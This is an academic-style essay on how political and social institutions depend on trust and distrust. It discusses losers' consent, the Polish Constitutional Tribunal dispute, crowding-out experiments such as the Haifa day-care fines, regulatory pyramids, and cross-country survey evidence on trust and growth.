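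The pulley works only under certain conditions. Supporting the institution must take less sacrifice, and be easier to observe, than the behaviour it is meant to secure. Support must also be a good enough sign of honesty, or strangers would lose by trusting supporters. The institution must be efficient. When each unit contributed produced three units of incentives, some cooperation survived even where honouring trust took over three times the sacrifice that reputation alone could sustain. When each unit produced only a third of a unit, the institution made little difference. Enough people must also be patient. Where people are very patient and cooperation is easy, they cooperate without the institution, and having it leaves them up to 1% worse off.

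The regress stops in this model because strangers avoid a known cheat to protect themselves and need no sense of duty to do so. However, Lie-Panis and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not let people subvert the institution for their own gain or differ in power. These omissions are serious for anyone worried about ministers and judges. A detective who could jail his critics would have had much less reason to care what they said about him.

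When the stranger acts on this reputation, she is only predicting that a patient man will protect his future income. That is reliance, although the paper calls it trust. The paper also says that institutions require "intrinsic honesty", and cites a study of 23 societies in which people were more honest where institutions were better. This fits the model, but we would also see it if good institutions made people honest. Nobody in the model is honest against their own interest, so a village of purely self-interested people would do just as well if they were far-sighted.

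The model therefore supports the view that safeguards can work without trust, but not the view that they can support themselves entirely. The village needed mostly accurate gossip and broad agreement on what counted as taking too much wood, and a divided country may have neither. A judge who bends the law to jail one side's candidate may improve her reputation if the other side's voters approve.

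### Why losers leave office

In March 1801 President John Adams handed power to Thomas Jefferson. Adams's party had jailed editors who supported Jefferson, and many of its members thought Jefferson would ruin the country. Political scientists call this willingness to accept defeat losers' consent. It is the best-known reason for thinking democracy needs trust between opponents, because losers will leave office only if they expect the winners to hold another election.

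Suppose a defeated party values its future turns in office at 20 if the winners go on holding fair elections, and at nothing if they don't. Refusing to leave is worth 8 on average, allowing for the risk of prison. If e is the chance that the winners will hold fair elections, the party does better to leave when

20e > 8, or e > 0.4.

If judges and soldiers would almost certainly remove a losing party that refused to leave office, refusing might be worth only 1, and e would only need to be above 0.05. If refusing is still worth 8 but the party's leaders expect the winners to prosecute them in any case, which lowers the value of leaving by 10, leaving is better only when 20e − 10 > 8, or e > 0.9. Strong safeguards therefore reduce how much confidence losers need in winners, but they depend on the willingness of soldiers and judges to act, who will also be guessing what everyone else will do.

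Some evidence suggests such beliefs about opponents affect how ordinary voters behave. Braley, Lenz and Adjodah, in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, surveyed 1,973 Americans and found partisans were more willing to subvert democratic norms the more they believed the other side would. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, the researchers told partisans that their opponents were more committed to these norms than they had thought. The partisans then became more committed to the norms and less willing to vote for candidates who break them. A background post on the study compares this to the security dilemma between states, in which each side arms or attacks because it fears the other will.

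These are survey answers, and people may act differently when an actual election is at stake. But the experiments are better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the belief and the commitment changed with it. Correcting people's beliefs helps only when they think worse of their opponents than they should. If the other side really is planning to steal the election, accurate information will make things worse.

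### Trust about the ground rules

The losers don't have to trust the winners very much. They may expect the new government to wreck the schools and give contracts to its friends, as long as they trust it to hold the next election. In *Basic Democratic Trust* (2023), a working paper of Central European University's Democracy Institute, the political scientist Andreas Schedler calls this limited confidence "basic democratic trust". Its opposite is "enemyopia", the conviction that others are willing to subvert democracy.

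He separates democratic procedures from policy decisions, which helps explain how democracy can need both trust and distrust. He argues that a loss of trust over the ground rules threatens democracy itself, but that outside them the role of trust is contingent, so Ruth can distrust the other party's plans for hospitals without endangering democracy. Review of Democracy's *Launch of CEU Democracy Institute Working Paper Series* (2023) quotes him as saying that democracy is held together by "firm, tacit, mutual expectations of norm compliance".

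Tacit expectations sound more like Luhmann's confidence than trust. Ruth may expect her opponents to hold an election because they have committed themselves to democracy, or only because the army would arrest them otherwise. Schedler's argument shows that a democracy needs this expectation, but Ruth could hold it for either reason.

The limits of the ground rules are also hard to define. Cancelling an election clearly breaks them, but redrawing electoral districts to help one's own party is a harder case. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* reports that experts' ratings of how well the United States upholds particular democratic principles were mostly stable, but fell significantly on a few, including fair district boundaries and not using government agencies to punish opponents. When rules break down one at a time, people may disagree for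 years about whether the other side has broken the important ones.

Political opponents are sometimes real enemies, although the word *Enemyopia* suggests a defect of eyesight. The German conservatives who helped Hitler into office would have done better to fear him more. *The Politics of Enemies*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, also suggests that the friendly relations people think opponents have lost may never have existed. Adams and Jefferson had little goodwill for each other in 1801, but Adams still handed over the presidency. This gives some support to Schedler's narrow version, which doesn't require opponents to like each other.

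Jan-Werner Müller extends the requirement to ordinary voters. In *Political Trust in the New Age of Autocratization*, he argues that citizens have to assume their fellow citizens are "reasonable" in John Rawls's sense, roughly that they are willing to live by fair terms of cooperation if others are too. Voters can betray this trust by electing an aspiring autocrat. Müller thinks these voters then have a special burden to disavow at least the policies that could lead towards autocracy, whereas public debate has often put the burden on liberals to show them empathy.

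This seems fair to someone who knew what the candidate would do. It is harsher on a voter who wanted lower taxes and had never heard of the constitutional court, since she may have been careless but betrayed nobody. The secret ballot makes it difficult to distinguish these two kinds of voter, and Ruth may suspect everyone who put up the candidate's poster. Müller considers open voting as a way to increase trust and rejects it outright. Ruth could then see how her neighbours had voted, but so could the mayor. Müller is more willing to consider militant democracy, in which the state restricts parties that threaten to abolish democracy. He finds this dangerous, though not illegitimate in itself, and whoever decides which parties are a threat would also need to be watched.

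### Citizens as the last guardians

When judges and legislators fail, people usually say that voters must restrain them, but no voter can do this alone. In *Trust Your Compatriots, but Count Your Change* (2008), the political theorist Patti Lenard argues that democracies depend on people obeying the law voluntarily, which requires them to trust each other. She wants citizens to be vigilant towards officials, but thinks it is a mistake to make distrust the central element of democracy. In *Democratic Politics and the Circles of Trust* (2021), Destri associates Lenard and the philosopher Philip Pettit with the view that citizens who trust one another can monitor the government together.

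The word *jointly* matters because each person's decision to protest depends on how many others she expects to join. Suppose the mayor of Ruth's town abolishes the post of auditor, and will back down only if at least 3,000 people protest. Ruth gains 4 if she joins a protest that succeeds and loses 6 if she joins one that is too small, because the mayor remembers who was there. She should go if she thinks the chance of a large enough crowd is above 60%. If everyone thinks it is 50%, they all stay at home, even if every one of them wants the auditor back.

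So far this shows only that Ruth has to rely on the others to turn up, which they might do out of anger or because their friends are going. But the mayor can offer to repair the roads on the west side if its residents stay at home. It would then be in their interest to accept, and Ruth, who lives on the east side, would have to count on them to refuse. She would need them to care about the auditor or about her, so she would have to trust them in the full sense. This is also a better argument for Lenard's position than voluntary obedience, since people may pay their taxes only because the tax office would notice if they didn't.

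Destri warns that trust among citizens isn't enough, because in modern democracies representatives make the laws. She thinks there are good reasons to doubt that citizens' trust in them is usually justified. Some populist parties, such as Italy's Five Star Movement, conclude that voters should bind representatives with instructions. Destri rejects this as impractical and undesirable, arguing that it misunderstands how representation works. She wants to keep the language of trust because it acknowledges that representatives have discretion and citizens are vulnerable to it. She considers this compatible with mistrust and some oversight. Her conclusion is modest, since people can call representatives trustees and still check up on them, as clients do with their accountants.

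### Trust that comes out of conflict

All these arguments seem to require trust to exist before the institutions that depend on it. The philosopher Rainer Forst questions this order in *The Justification of Trust in Conflict* (2022). He agrees that an institution is "no perfect machine" and depends on the people in charge acting responsibly. But he thinks many modern forms of trust develop through conflict, when opponents find that they can disagree without one side trying to dominate the other. He rejects the common assumption that trust grows mainly among people who know each other well or share an identity.

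He explains this by arguing that opponents can enter a "relation of justification", in which each side accepts that it owes the other reasons. Suppose Ruth loses her case against the stadium. The council had to publish its reasons and answer her evidence, and she can still appeal. The ruling goes against her immediate interest in keeping her house, but she still has a say, which is also in her interest. If this happens several times, and her side sometimes wins, she may trust the council's lawyers more than she did before the first case.

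Forst (2026), in *Toward a Critical Theory of Trust*, applies this to a 2020 decision by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court held that a state could ban judges and prosecutors from wearing Islamic headscarves during proceedings, partly because a headscarf might damage trust in the courts' neutrality. Forst replies that the court turned a social prejudice into a legal reason. People who are suspicious of such a judge at first might learn to trust her by watching her apply the law, but a ban prevents this. The example is a warning against protecting whatever trust already exists, since some may rest on prejudice.

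On Forst's view, the regress looks more like a spiral, because a little trust allows people to hold a hearing, and a fair hearing produces more trust. This is plausible for a country where the first hearings were reasonably fair, but it doesn't explain how those hearings came about. If a hearing is a sham because the council has already signed the contract, Ruth will learn to distrust the next one. Forst accepts that excluded people may have to fight for equal standing before justified trust can develop. In Birmingham, people did this through a boycott.

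### The judgment nobody printed

Hardin would probably reply that stable expectations and self-interest are enough here. A party leaves office because it hopes to return, and a judge applies the law because she expects others to enforce it against her if she doesn't, so neither has to believe that others are sincere. The circle of guardians and the Japanese detectives both support this view. Kołczyńska's *Does political trust strengthen democracy?* also supports it, reporting that institutions in Spain remained stable after political trust fell sharply.

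The usual objection to relying on self-interest is that people will keep a rule only while doing so benefits them. *Social and Cultural Preconditions* points out that opportunists will break a rule when it helps them, even if they benefit from others keeping it. Ivison (2023), in *Democratic Trust and Injustice*, imagines a government that respects Aboriginal treaty rights mainly because it fears international sanctions. If the sanctions turn out to be weak, it loses its main reason to respect those rights. Ivison also describes how Australia's government, with the support of both major parties, suspended the Racial Discrimination Act in 2007 so that it could impose special measures on Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory.

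Poland's Constitutional Tribunal provides a more detailed test. In October 2015, shortly before an election, the majority led by the Civic Platform party chose five judges for the Tribunal. Three of the seats became vacant before the new parliament met, but the other two did not until December, so they were for the new parliament to fill. The constitution gives the president no part in choosing these judges, and earlier presidents had routinely sworn them in. President Andrzej Duda, who came from the opposing Law and Justice party, refused to swear in any of the five. After Law and Justice won the election, the new parliament chose five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them within hours. The Tribunal ruled that three of the original judges were validly elected, but Duda still did not swear them in.

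Parliament then passed a law that made it much harder for the Tribunal to decide cases. In March 2016 the Tribunal struck the law down. Its judgments take effect when the government publishes them, as the constitution requires, but the government did not publish this one. Prosecutors could have investigated but declined to, and the justice minister had just taken charge of the prosecution service. The written rule was sound, but compliance depended on the government that the Tribunal was supposed to restrain, and enforcement depended on prosecutors who worked for one of that government's ministers.

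Law and Justice seemed to have good selfish reasons for restraint, because it would lose power one day and its opponents could copy its methods. It lost power in 2023, and the new government also stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, arguing that the Tribunal included improperly chosen judges. Perhaps Law and Justice's leaders misjudged their interests, in which case self-interest is an unreliable safeguard. Or perhaps they reasonably thought that eight years with a friendly court were worth the retaliation, in which case self-interest was a reason to break the rule. Either way, Hardin needs more than self-interest to explain why governments in other countries publish judgments they dislike.

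The parties lacked a commitment to the rule, and it is less clear that more trust would have helped. If Civic Platform had trusted Law and Justice, it might not have tried to fill the two extra seats, and Law and Justice would have had a weaker excuse. But Law and Justice may have wanted to control the Tribunal anyway, in which case trusting it would have been a mistake.

Hardin's account better explains what happened in 2023, when Law and Justice left office after losing its majority. *Popular sovereignty on trial* describes parties like this, which erode checks on their power while staying within formal electoral rules. Not all of the party's supporters had insisted that it accept defeat. In a survey of Polish voters, about 40% of those with average loyalty to either of the two main parties supported cancelling and rerunning an election that their party had unexpectedly lost. But Law and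 Justice still had a friendly president who could veto laws and a good chance of winning again, and in 2025 its candidate won the presidency. A party in that position can accept defeat without thinking well of the people who beat it.

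## Does control drive out the good conduct it is meant to secure?

Hume advised constitutional designers to treat every office-holder as a knave, and assumed that honest ones would behave just as well under the resulting rules. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey argues in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that some would behave worse, because laws written to stop opportunists can destroy other people's goodwill towards the state. Economists call it crowding out when controls or payments meant to secure good behaviour weaken people's willingness to behave well.

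Frey still wants controls. He thinks a constitution has to be strict enough to deter exploitation but should also convey trust in citizens and politicians. He hopes active participation will sustain civic virtue, and points to Switzerland, where people evade less tax in cantons that let them vote directly on more government decisions.

Control might drive out good conduct for several reasons. Suppose Ruth works in a library and often stays late to help a student find a book. A new manager installs a clock to record when she leaves, and he docks her pay if she goes before six. She may take the clock as a sign that he thinks she is lazy, and stop doing him favours. She may also feel that staying until six no longer shows any goodwill, because now she has to. Or she may come to see the deduction as the price of leaving early, and choose to pay it on sunny days.

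These explanations call for different remedies. If the clock offends Ruth because it singles her out, the manager could install one in every library and clock in himself. But that wouldn't keep her at work on sunny evenings. For that, he would need to increase the deduction or give her a good reason to stay.

How much crowding out matters depends on how much harm a dishonest person can do. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) identify two usual arguments for strict constitutions. One is that people are knaves unless constrained, and the other is that bad conduct does disproportionate harm, so designers should plan for the worst case. Crowding out is a much better objection to the first argument than to the second.

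In the earlier example, an honest official brings a gain of 1 and a dishonest one a loss of 99, which safeguards cut to 4. If 90% of officials are honest, the average result is a loss of 9 without safeguards (0.9 − 9.9) and a gain of 0.5 with them (0.9 − 0.4). If the safeguards offend so many officials that only 70% remain honest, the average result is a loss of 0.5 (0.7 − 1.2). That is seriously worse than a gain of 0.5, but still far better than the loss of 9 without safeguards. Even if every official became dishonest, the average loss would be only 4.

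If a dishonest official could do only 2 units of harm, and safeguards cut this to 1, the same fall in honesty from 90% to 70% would make the safeguards a mistake. The average result would drop from 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2) to 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). Frey's objection is therefore a good reason for light controls where dishonesty does little harm, as with ministers' taxi receipts, but a poor one where it could do great harm, as with command of the army.

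Another reply is that lenient constitutions may not produce better politicians. *In defense of knavish constitutions*, a paper in *Public Choice*, argues that politics creates knaves under any constitution, and that constraints cultivate virtue better than their absence does. Experiments can test whether control makes people less generous over an afternoon, but they can't easily test this claim, which is about careers that last for decades.

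### A minimum of ten points

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) gave one player, the agent, 120 points. The agent decided how many to give up, and a second player, the principal, received two points for each. The principal could either impose a minimum or leave the amount entirely to the agent. A selfish agent gives nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so if all agents were selfish, the principal would always earn more by imposing it.

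Agents gave less on average when the principal imposed a minimum than when the principal left them free. With a minimum of 5 points, they gave about 12 instead of about 25. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 17.5 instead of about 23. With a minimum of 20, the difference almost disappeared, at about 25 and 27. Most of the agents who reacted badly to control said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

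The averages combine two opposite reactions. Imagine that selfish agents give 0 when free and 10 under a minimum of 10, while generous agents give 40 when free and 25 when controlled. Control then gains 10 points from each selfish agent and loses 15 from each generous one. If s is the share of selfish agents, it pays when

10s > 15(1 − s), or s > 0.6.

So Hume's advice would be good in a group with 70% knaves and bad in a group with 50%, even though control offends generous people equally in both.

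Later experiments found a smaller effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the lower minimums four times, with 476 students from different subject pools. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to significantly undermine the incentives. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". Some people do seem to resent control and give less because of it, but the original experiment probably exaggerates how often the principal ends up poorer.

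Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in which 228 people received the same fee whatever anyone decided. In this version, the hidden costs of control did significantly outweigh its benefits. People apparently resent control more, or at least act on their resentment more, when doing so costs them no money.

This raises doubts about survey evidence, including some later work by Katrin Schmelz, one of the same authors. Towards the end of Germany's first COVID-19 lockdown in 2020, she asked 4,799 people how far they would support various measures if these were voluntary and if the government enforced them. A substantial share supported the measures more if they were voluntary. This reaction was common for vaccination and a tracing app, but rare for masks. It was also less common among people who trusted the government and those who had grown up in East Germany.

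Schmelz's respondents, like the players on a flat fee, lost nothing by objecting. When the French government announced in July 2021 that people would need a health pass to enter cafés, nearly a million booked a vaccination within about a day. Evidently, many people who dislike compulsion give in to it. But the bookings don't show how many of them trusted the government less afterwards, or how they responded the next time it asked them to do something voluntarily.

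Her comparison between measures is more informative than the overall level of resentment, because respondents had equally little at stake in every answer. It suggests that a government should consider enforcement one measure at a time. Her finding about trust points to a harder problem. A distrusted government can expect less voluntary cooperation, so it needs enforcement more, but its enforcement is also likely to cause more resentment.

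### Ten shekels for being late

The best-known example of crowding out comes from private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four, but some parents regularly came late, and a teacher had to wait with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late arrivals at ten centres for four weeks. Six, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late.

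Before the fine, these six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. While it was in force, they averaged about 16. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but late arrivals stayed high, averaging almost 19 a week over the final four weeks. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

The popular explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) call "intuitively powerful", is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. Before, they had thought of it as a kindness they shouldn't exploit. The price was also low. A babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the 10-shekel fine would have paid for 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting.

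Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve virtue. The contract specified when the centre closed but not what would happen to parents who came late. A parent might have feared that the owner would eventually expel the child. If he put the chance of this at 5%, and the trouble it would cause him at 1,000 shekels, being late had an expected cost of 50 shekels. Once the fine was introduced, he might have concluded that the worst that could happen was a bill for 10 shekels. A parent who valued an extra half-hour at 15 shekels would then have been punctual before the fine and late after it, without becoming any more selfish.

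This explanation accounts more easily for what happened when the fine ended, because parents had learned that the owner was mild and they had no reason to forget it. The explanation based on kindness needs an extra assumption, which Gneezy and Rustichini call "once a commodity, always a commodity". They conclude that their data can't settle the matter.

Another of their experiments gives the commodity explanation some support. They paid participants 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and offered some a bonus for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel did worse than those offered no bonus. Participants faced no threat in this experiment, so they can't have done worse because they stopped worrying about one. The tiny bonus seems instead to have changed how they saw the task.

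Either way, the size of the fine mattered. The Haifa fine changed how parents thought about being late but was too small to deter them. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, and mention that many American centres charge a large fee that rises with the delay.

### The trouble with a fairly good court

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, argue that moderate enforcement can be worse for honesty than either weak or strong enforcement. In their game, the first player could refuse to deal, leaving both players with 50 cents, or offer the second player a contract. If the second player kept the contract, each got $1.50. If he broke it, a card was drawn, which made him liable with probability p. If he was liable, the first player still got $1.50 and he got $1.20. Otherwise, the first player got 20 cents and he got $2.50.

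A second player who cares only about money will break the contract when

1.20p + 2.50(1 − p) > 1.50, or p < 0.77.

The first player gains by offering a contract, even to someone certain to break it, when

1.50p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.50, or p > 0.23.

When the probability of enforcement is between 0.23 and 0.77, the first player has no reason to care whom she deals with, because the court compensates her often enough. Cheats therefore get as many contracts as honest people and earn more from each. Bohnet and her colleagues assume that traits spread when they earn people more, so honesty gradually disappears. Below 0.23, people offer contracts only to those they think are honest, so honest people earn more. Above 0.77, everyone keeps their contracts, so it makes no difference who is honest.

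They tested this with 154 participants at Berkeley and Harvard, who played nine rounds, mostly with a different partner each time. The chance of enforcement was 10% (weak), 50% (moderate) or 90% (strong) in the first three rounds, then 10% for everyone in the last six. In the sessions with changing partners, second players kept 86% of contracts in the first three rounds when enforcement was strong, 51% when it was weak and 32% when it was moderate. Over the last six rounds, the share of contracts kept rose from 41% to 77%.

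These percentages leave out the contracts that nobody offered. In the final round, 35 of the 69 first players refused to deal, and only 26 of the 69 possible deals (38%) succeeded, compared with 86% under strong enforcement. Weak law did lead to a fair amount of honesty among people who dealt with each other, but partly by deterring others from dealing at all.

The evidence that moderate enforcement did lasting damage is also patchy. In the Berkeley groups, players who had started with moderate enforcement kept 2 of 12 contracts in the first three rounds after the change, while players who had weak enforcement from the start kept 13 of 17. At Harvard, the players who had started with moderate enforcement did better, keeping 10 of 13 contracts against 20 of 31. In a statistical model that combined the sessions, past enforcement did help to predict whether people kept their contracts. But each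 university had only one group for each enforcement history, so a few unusual students could have made a large difference.

A more recent study is more favourable to strong enforcement. In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) find that trust, which they define as the belief that others are trustworthy, becomes more useful as enforcement improves. As with Ruth and the car dealer, a court that limits a buyer's losses lets her act on that belief, and honest sellers can then show that she was right.

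Frey has defended crowding out against economists who doubted that it had much practical importance. After surveying laboratory and field evidence, Frey concluded that crowding out is real and can "in specific cases" outweigh the ordinary effect of rewards and penalties. The qualification matters because Frey also found evidence of crowding in, where an outside measure strengthens people's willingness to behave well.

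### What targets miss

It is much harder to measure what a good teacher gives her pupils than to count the points an agent gives up in an experiment. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that trying to measure such work was damaging the professions. Governments had set targets for teachers, doctors and police officers, and had often chosen indicators because they were easy to measure. Professionals had to satisfy these indicators, and spent time documenting their work that they could have spent doing it. O'Neill compared this to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing.

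Suppose a ministry judges schools by the share of pupils who pass an exam. In a year group of 100, a teacher knows that 60 will pass and 30 will fail whatever she does, and that the other 10 could pass or fail depending on her help. If she wants to protect the school, she will spend all her spare time on those 10. The other 90 will get less attention, although many of them could have learned a great deal.

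The target can redirect the teacher's effort in this way even if she is as dedicated as ever, so this isn't crowding out. Crowding out may come later, if she finds that nobody with power over her cares whether the weakest pupils learn to read, and she gives up or leaves the profession. The ministry would then be wrong to treat the result as proof that teachers need tighter control.

English hospitals provide evidence for both sides. In the early 2000s the government set a four-hour limit on patients' stays in emergency departments. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how some patients were kept waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours were counted only from when a patient went in. But Carol Propper and her colleagues found that targets for planned treatment cut waiting times in England compared with Scotland, which had no such regime. Someone who got a new hip six months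 sooner might reasonably accept some distortion in return.

Leaving professionals alone can be much worse. A public inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies died there than expected at a typical unit. An anaesthetist there had been raising concerns for years. His colleagues wanted to be good doctors and the public respected them, but this did not prevent the deaths.

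O'Neill wanted what she called intelligent accountability, in which professionals have some freedom to govern themselves but must explain their work to independent people who know enough to judge it. If a surgical unit has an unusually high death rate among babies, experienced surgeons should visit to find out whether the unit is careless or takes the sickest babies. A fine based on the death rate would encourage the unit to turn those babies away.

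Her aim was well-placed trust, which people give to the trustworthy and refuse to everyone else. She doubted that publishing more information would achieve this by itself, because people need to be able to check and question what they hear. Ruth can learn more from a surgeon who answers her questions, and from an inspector with no reason to flatter him, than from a spreadsheet of 400 hospital indicators. She still has to place some trust in the inspector, so O'Neill's remedy reduces the number of people she has to judge, but not to zero.

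### Up the pyramid

John Braithwaite, who wants institutions built on distrust and a culture of trust, accepts that distrust can damage relationships and workplaces. But he points out that the more people trust, the more opportunities there are to betray them (Braithwaite 1998). If institutions guard against betrayal well enough, he argues, people can safely trust each other in daily life.

An inspector has to combine trust and distrust, since she represents an institution designed around distrust but deals with people face to face. Under the regulatory pyramid, which Braithwaite developed with the legal scholar Ian Ayres, she starts at the wide base with persuasion, which should settle most cases. She moves up only when the previous step has failed, first to warnings, then to penalties, and finally to closing the business down.

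Suppose an inspector visits a nursery at half past four and finds one carer looking after nine toddlers, when the rules allow five. The manager explains that the second carer goes home at four and that some parents are always late. He and the inspector talk about what could go wrong if a child were hurt and the only adult had to go with her to hospital. The manager himself decides to keep the second carer until five. If he does, the case is over.

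A month later the inspector returns unannounced and again finds nine toddlers and one carer. She sends a written warning that she will fine him if he doesn't comply within two weeks. If he ignores it, she fines him £2,000. A fine of £100 would be a bargain for him, as the ten shekels may have been for parents in Haifa, because the second carer's extra hours cost £300 a month.

If he pays and still changes nothing, she prosecutes. If a conviction doesn't change his behaviour, she suspends his licence until he has enough staff, and if he reopens and lets staffing fall short again, she revokes it. At any point before that, he can end the escalation by hiring someone, and her later visits go back to being conversations.

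The pyramid is useful because the inspector can't tell on the first visit what kind of manager she is dealing with. A conscientious one who made a mistake puts it right without feeling accused. A calculating one knows that tougher penalties come next and will usually comply before reaching them. This fits Sztompka's view that safeguards work best when officials seldom have to use them. A hopeless one loses his licence. If the inspector had begun with the £2,000 fine, she would have treated the conscientious manager as a knave, and he might have spent the next visit hiding things from her.

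The drawback is that the calculating manager is not punished for his first offence. If an inspector has a 50% chance of catching him in any year, he can break the rule for an average of two years before anyone speaks to him about it. If the chance is 10%, the average is ten years. The pyramid therefore needs frequent inspections, and inspectors should not start at the base when a single offence could be fatal. An inspector who finds a nursery's fire exit chained shut should close the nursery until somebody removes the chain. Braithwaite and Ayres treat persuasion as the normal starting point but allow exceptions.

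Friendly conversations can also turn into friendship, and an inspector who has known the manager for ten years may put off the warning letter because she likes him. Ayres and Braithwaite would reduce this risk by involving a third party with its own interest in seeing the rules followed. Here that could be a parents' association, which would see the inspector's reports and could complain if she did nothing.

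Toni Makkai and Braithwaite found some support for this style of inspection in Australian nursing homes. Homes tended to comply better at their next inspection if their inspectors had openly disapproved of failings while treating the staff with respect. Compliance got worse where inspectors humiliated staff or tolerated failings. The researchers did not assign inspectors to homes at random, so the homes may have differed in other ways. But the result at least counts against the idea that indulgence is the only alternative to harshness.

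### Controls that honest people accept

The experiments give some support to a warning against half-measures, but not to a general rule that less control produces better conduct. The five-point minimum, the ten-shekel fine and the court that caught half the cheats were all strong enough to change how people treated each other, but too weak to secure good conduct by themselves. Someone who can't impose a penalty or an inspection rate high enough to deter purely selfish people may do better to rely on persuasion and on choosing partners carefully, if a single betrayal would not be a disaster.

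Who imposes the control also seems to matter. Kosfeld and Falk ran another version of their game in which the experimenters, rather than the principal, set the minimum of 10 points. Agents gave considerably more than when a principal set it. In a later variant by other researchers, the hidden cost of control disappeared when the minimum bound both players. These results are encouraging for institutionalised distrust, because a law that requires every minister to publish her accounts resembles the experimenters' rule, and it also binds the people who passed it. Frey's objection is strongest against controls that officials can apply to people they dislike.

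A French city also tried fining late parents, but its scheme differed from the Haifa experiment in almost every respect. A working group that included parents helped prepare it. The city explained that lateness was hard on the staff, and said little about what it cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and as a last resort the city could exclude the child. After a year, lateness had fallen. We can't tell from one city which of these features reduced lateness. Parents may have responded to the threat of exclusion, which the fine in Haifa may have removed, rather than to consultation or fairness.

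## Do societies and governments work worse where trust is low?

Experiments with fines and minimum payments show how a few hundred people behave over a few hours or weeks. To study whole countries, researchers mostly compare survey answers about trust with economic growth, how citizens vote or the quality of government. Countries where people report more trust usually do better, but many of the relationships are weak, and it is often unclear whether trust produces good government or results from it.

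### What people mean when they say they trust

Since 1981, interviewers for the World Values Survey have asked people in dozens of countries whether "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". A person can believe both. Ruth may think that 95 people in 100 are honest and still pay a mechanic to look at every used car, because the other five could cost her thousands of pounds. If she says that she needs to be careful, researchers will probably count her as distrustful, although her caution is only mistrust. People who can't afford a loss also have more reason to be careful. Part of the gap in measured trust between rich and poor countries may therefore reflect how much people stand to lose, rather than how honest they think others are.

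Respondents also have different people in mind when they answer. Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith asked people in Britain whom they had been thinking of. Those who had thought of people they knew reported considerably more trust than those who had thought of strangers. Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel compared 51 countries and found that "most people" meant a narrower circle in some countries than in others. China's high score on the standard question partly reflects the narrower circle its respondents have in mind.

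A high score may also be a better sign of trustworthiness than of trust. Edward Glaeser and colleagues found that Harvard students who said most people can be trusted were hardly more willing than others to send money to a stranger in a trust game, but they returned more of the money a stranger sent them. If this holds for whole countries, a high-scoring country may prosper because its people are trustworthy, whether or not they trust each other.

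Questions about political trust vary more. According to *Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024), Eurobarometer respondents say whether they tend to trust an institution, European Social Survey respondents rate their trust from 0 to 10, and American and British election researchers ask whether people trust the government "to do what is right". Almost none of these questions separate distrust from a mere lack of trust, a distinction Bertsou makes. A score of 3 out of 10 could come from someone who thinks ministers are corrupt, or from someone who has no firm opinion and wants more information.

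Levi (1996), in *A State of Trust*, suggests measuring trust by what people do. By her measure, people trust when they go ahead with a deal and spend little of their own time or money checking the other side. Someone certain of being cheated also spends nothing on checking, but he doesn't make the deal. The drawback is that a car buyer with a warranty may also skip the mechanic's inspection, so Levi's measure counts her reliance on the courts as trust in the dealer.

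### Italian regions and national economies

The best-known case for trust comes from Italy, which extended regional government to the whole country in 1970. The new governments had similar structures but served very different regions. In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), Robert Putnam and his colleagues compared twenty regional governments on twelve measures of performance, from how promptly they passed their budgets to how many day-care centres they opened.

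One measure tested how officials treated the public. The researchers sent each region three letters with invented requests, including one about reimbursement for medical bills from a trip abroad. In Emilia-Romagna, in the north, officials answered two of the letters thoroughly within a week and the third after a single phone call. In Calabria, in the south, officials answered none of the letters, and one question remained unanswered after weeks of phone calls and a visit in person.

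Putnam found that Italian regions with a strong civic life had much better governments. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. He argued that people who join choirs and football clubs learn to trust and cooperate with each other, and then demand more of their officials. But his index of civic life did not measure trust. It combined newspaper readership, turnout in referendums, the number of sports and cultural associations, and how seldom people used their vote to back a particular candidate, a practice that was often a sign of patronage. His result is therefore strong evidence that some aspect of civic life goes with good government, but weaker evidence that this aspect is trust.

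Knack and Keefer (1997), in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, used survey answers about trust from 29 market economies. Annual growth was about 0.8 percentage points higher in countries where 10 percentage points more of the population trusted others, after allowing for factors such as education and initial income. Membership of formal groups was not linked to higher trust or better economic performance, which counts against Putnam's view that groups such as choirs build trust. Levi is also unsure how associations would produce trust in people outside them.

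An economy that grows by 2.8% a year instead of 2% will be about 22% larger after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. An extra 0.8 points a year is probably too large an estimate to take literally. In the surveys that Knack and Keefer used, about 56% of Danes and 25% of French people said most people can be trusted. Other things being equal, the estimate implies that Denmark should have grown about 2.5 points a year faster than France, but the two economies grew at similar rates in the 1980s.

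Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and colleagues later found that the result was sensitive to the choice of countries. Paul Zak and Knack's follow-up study added several low-trust countries, and its results held up better. *Social trust and patterns of growth* (Bjornskov, 2022) describes social trust as a robust determinant of long-run growth. The direction of the relationship therefore seems fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

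### What political trust predicts

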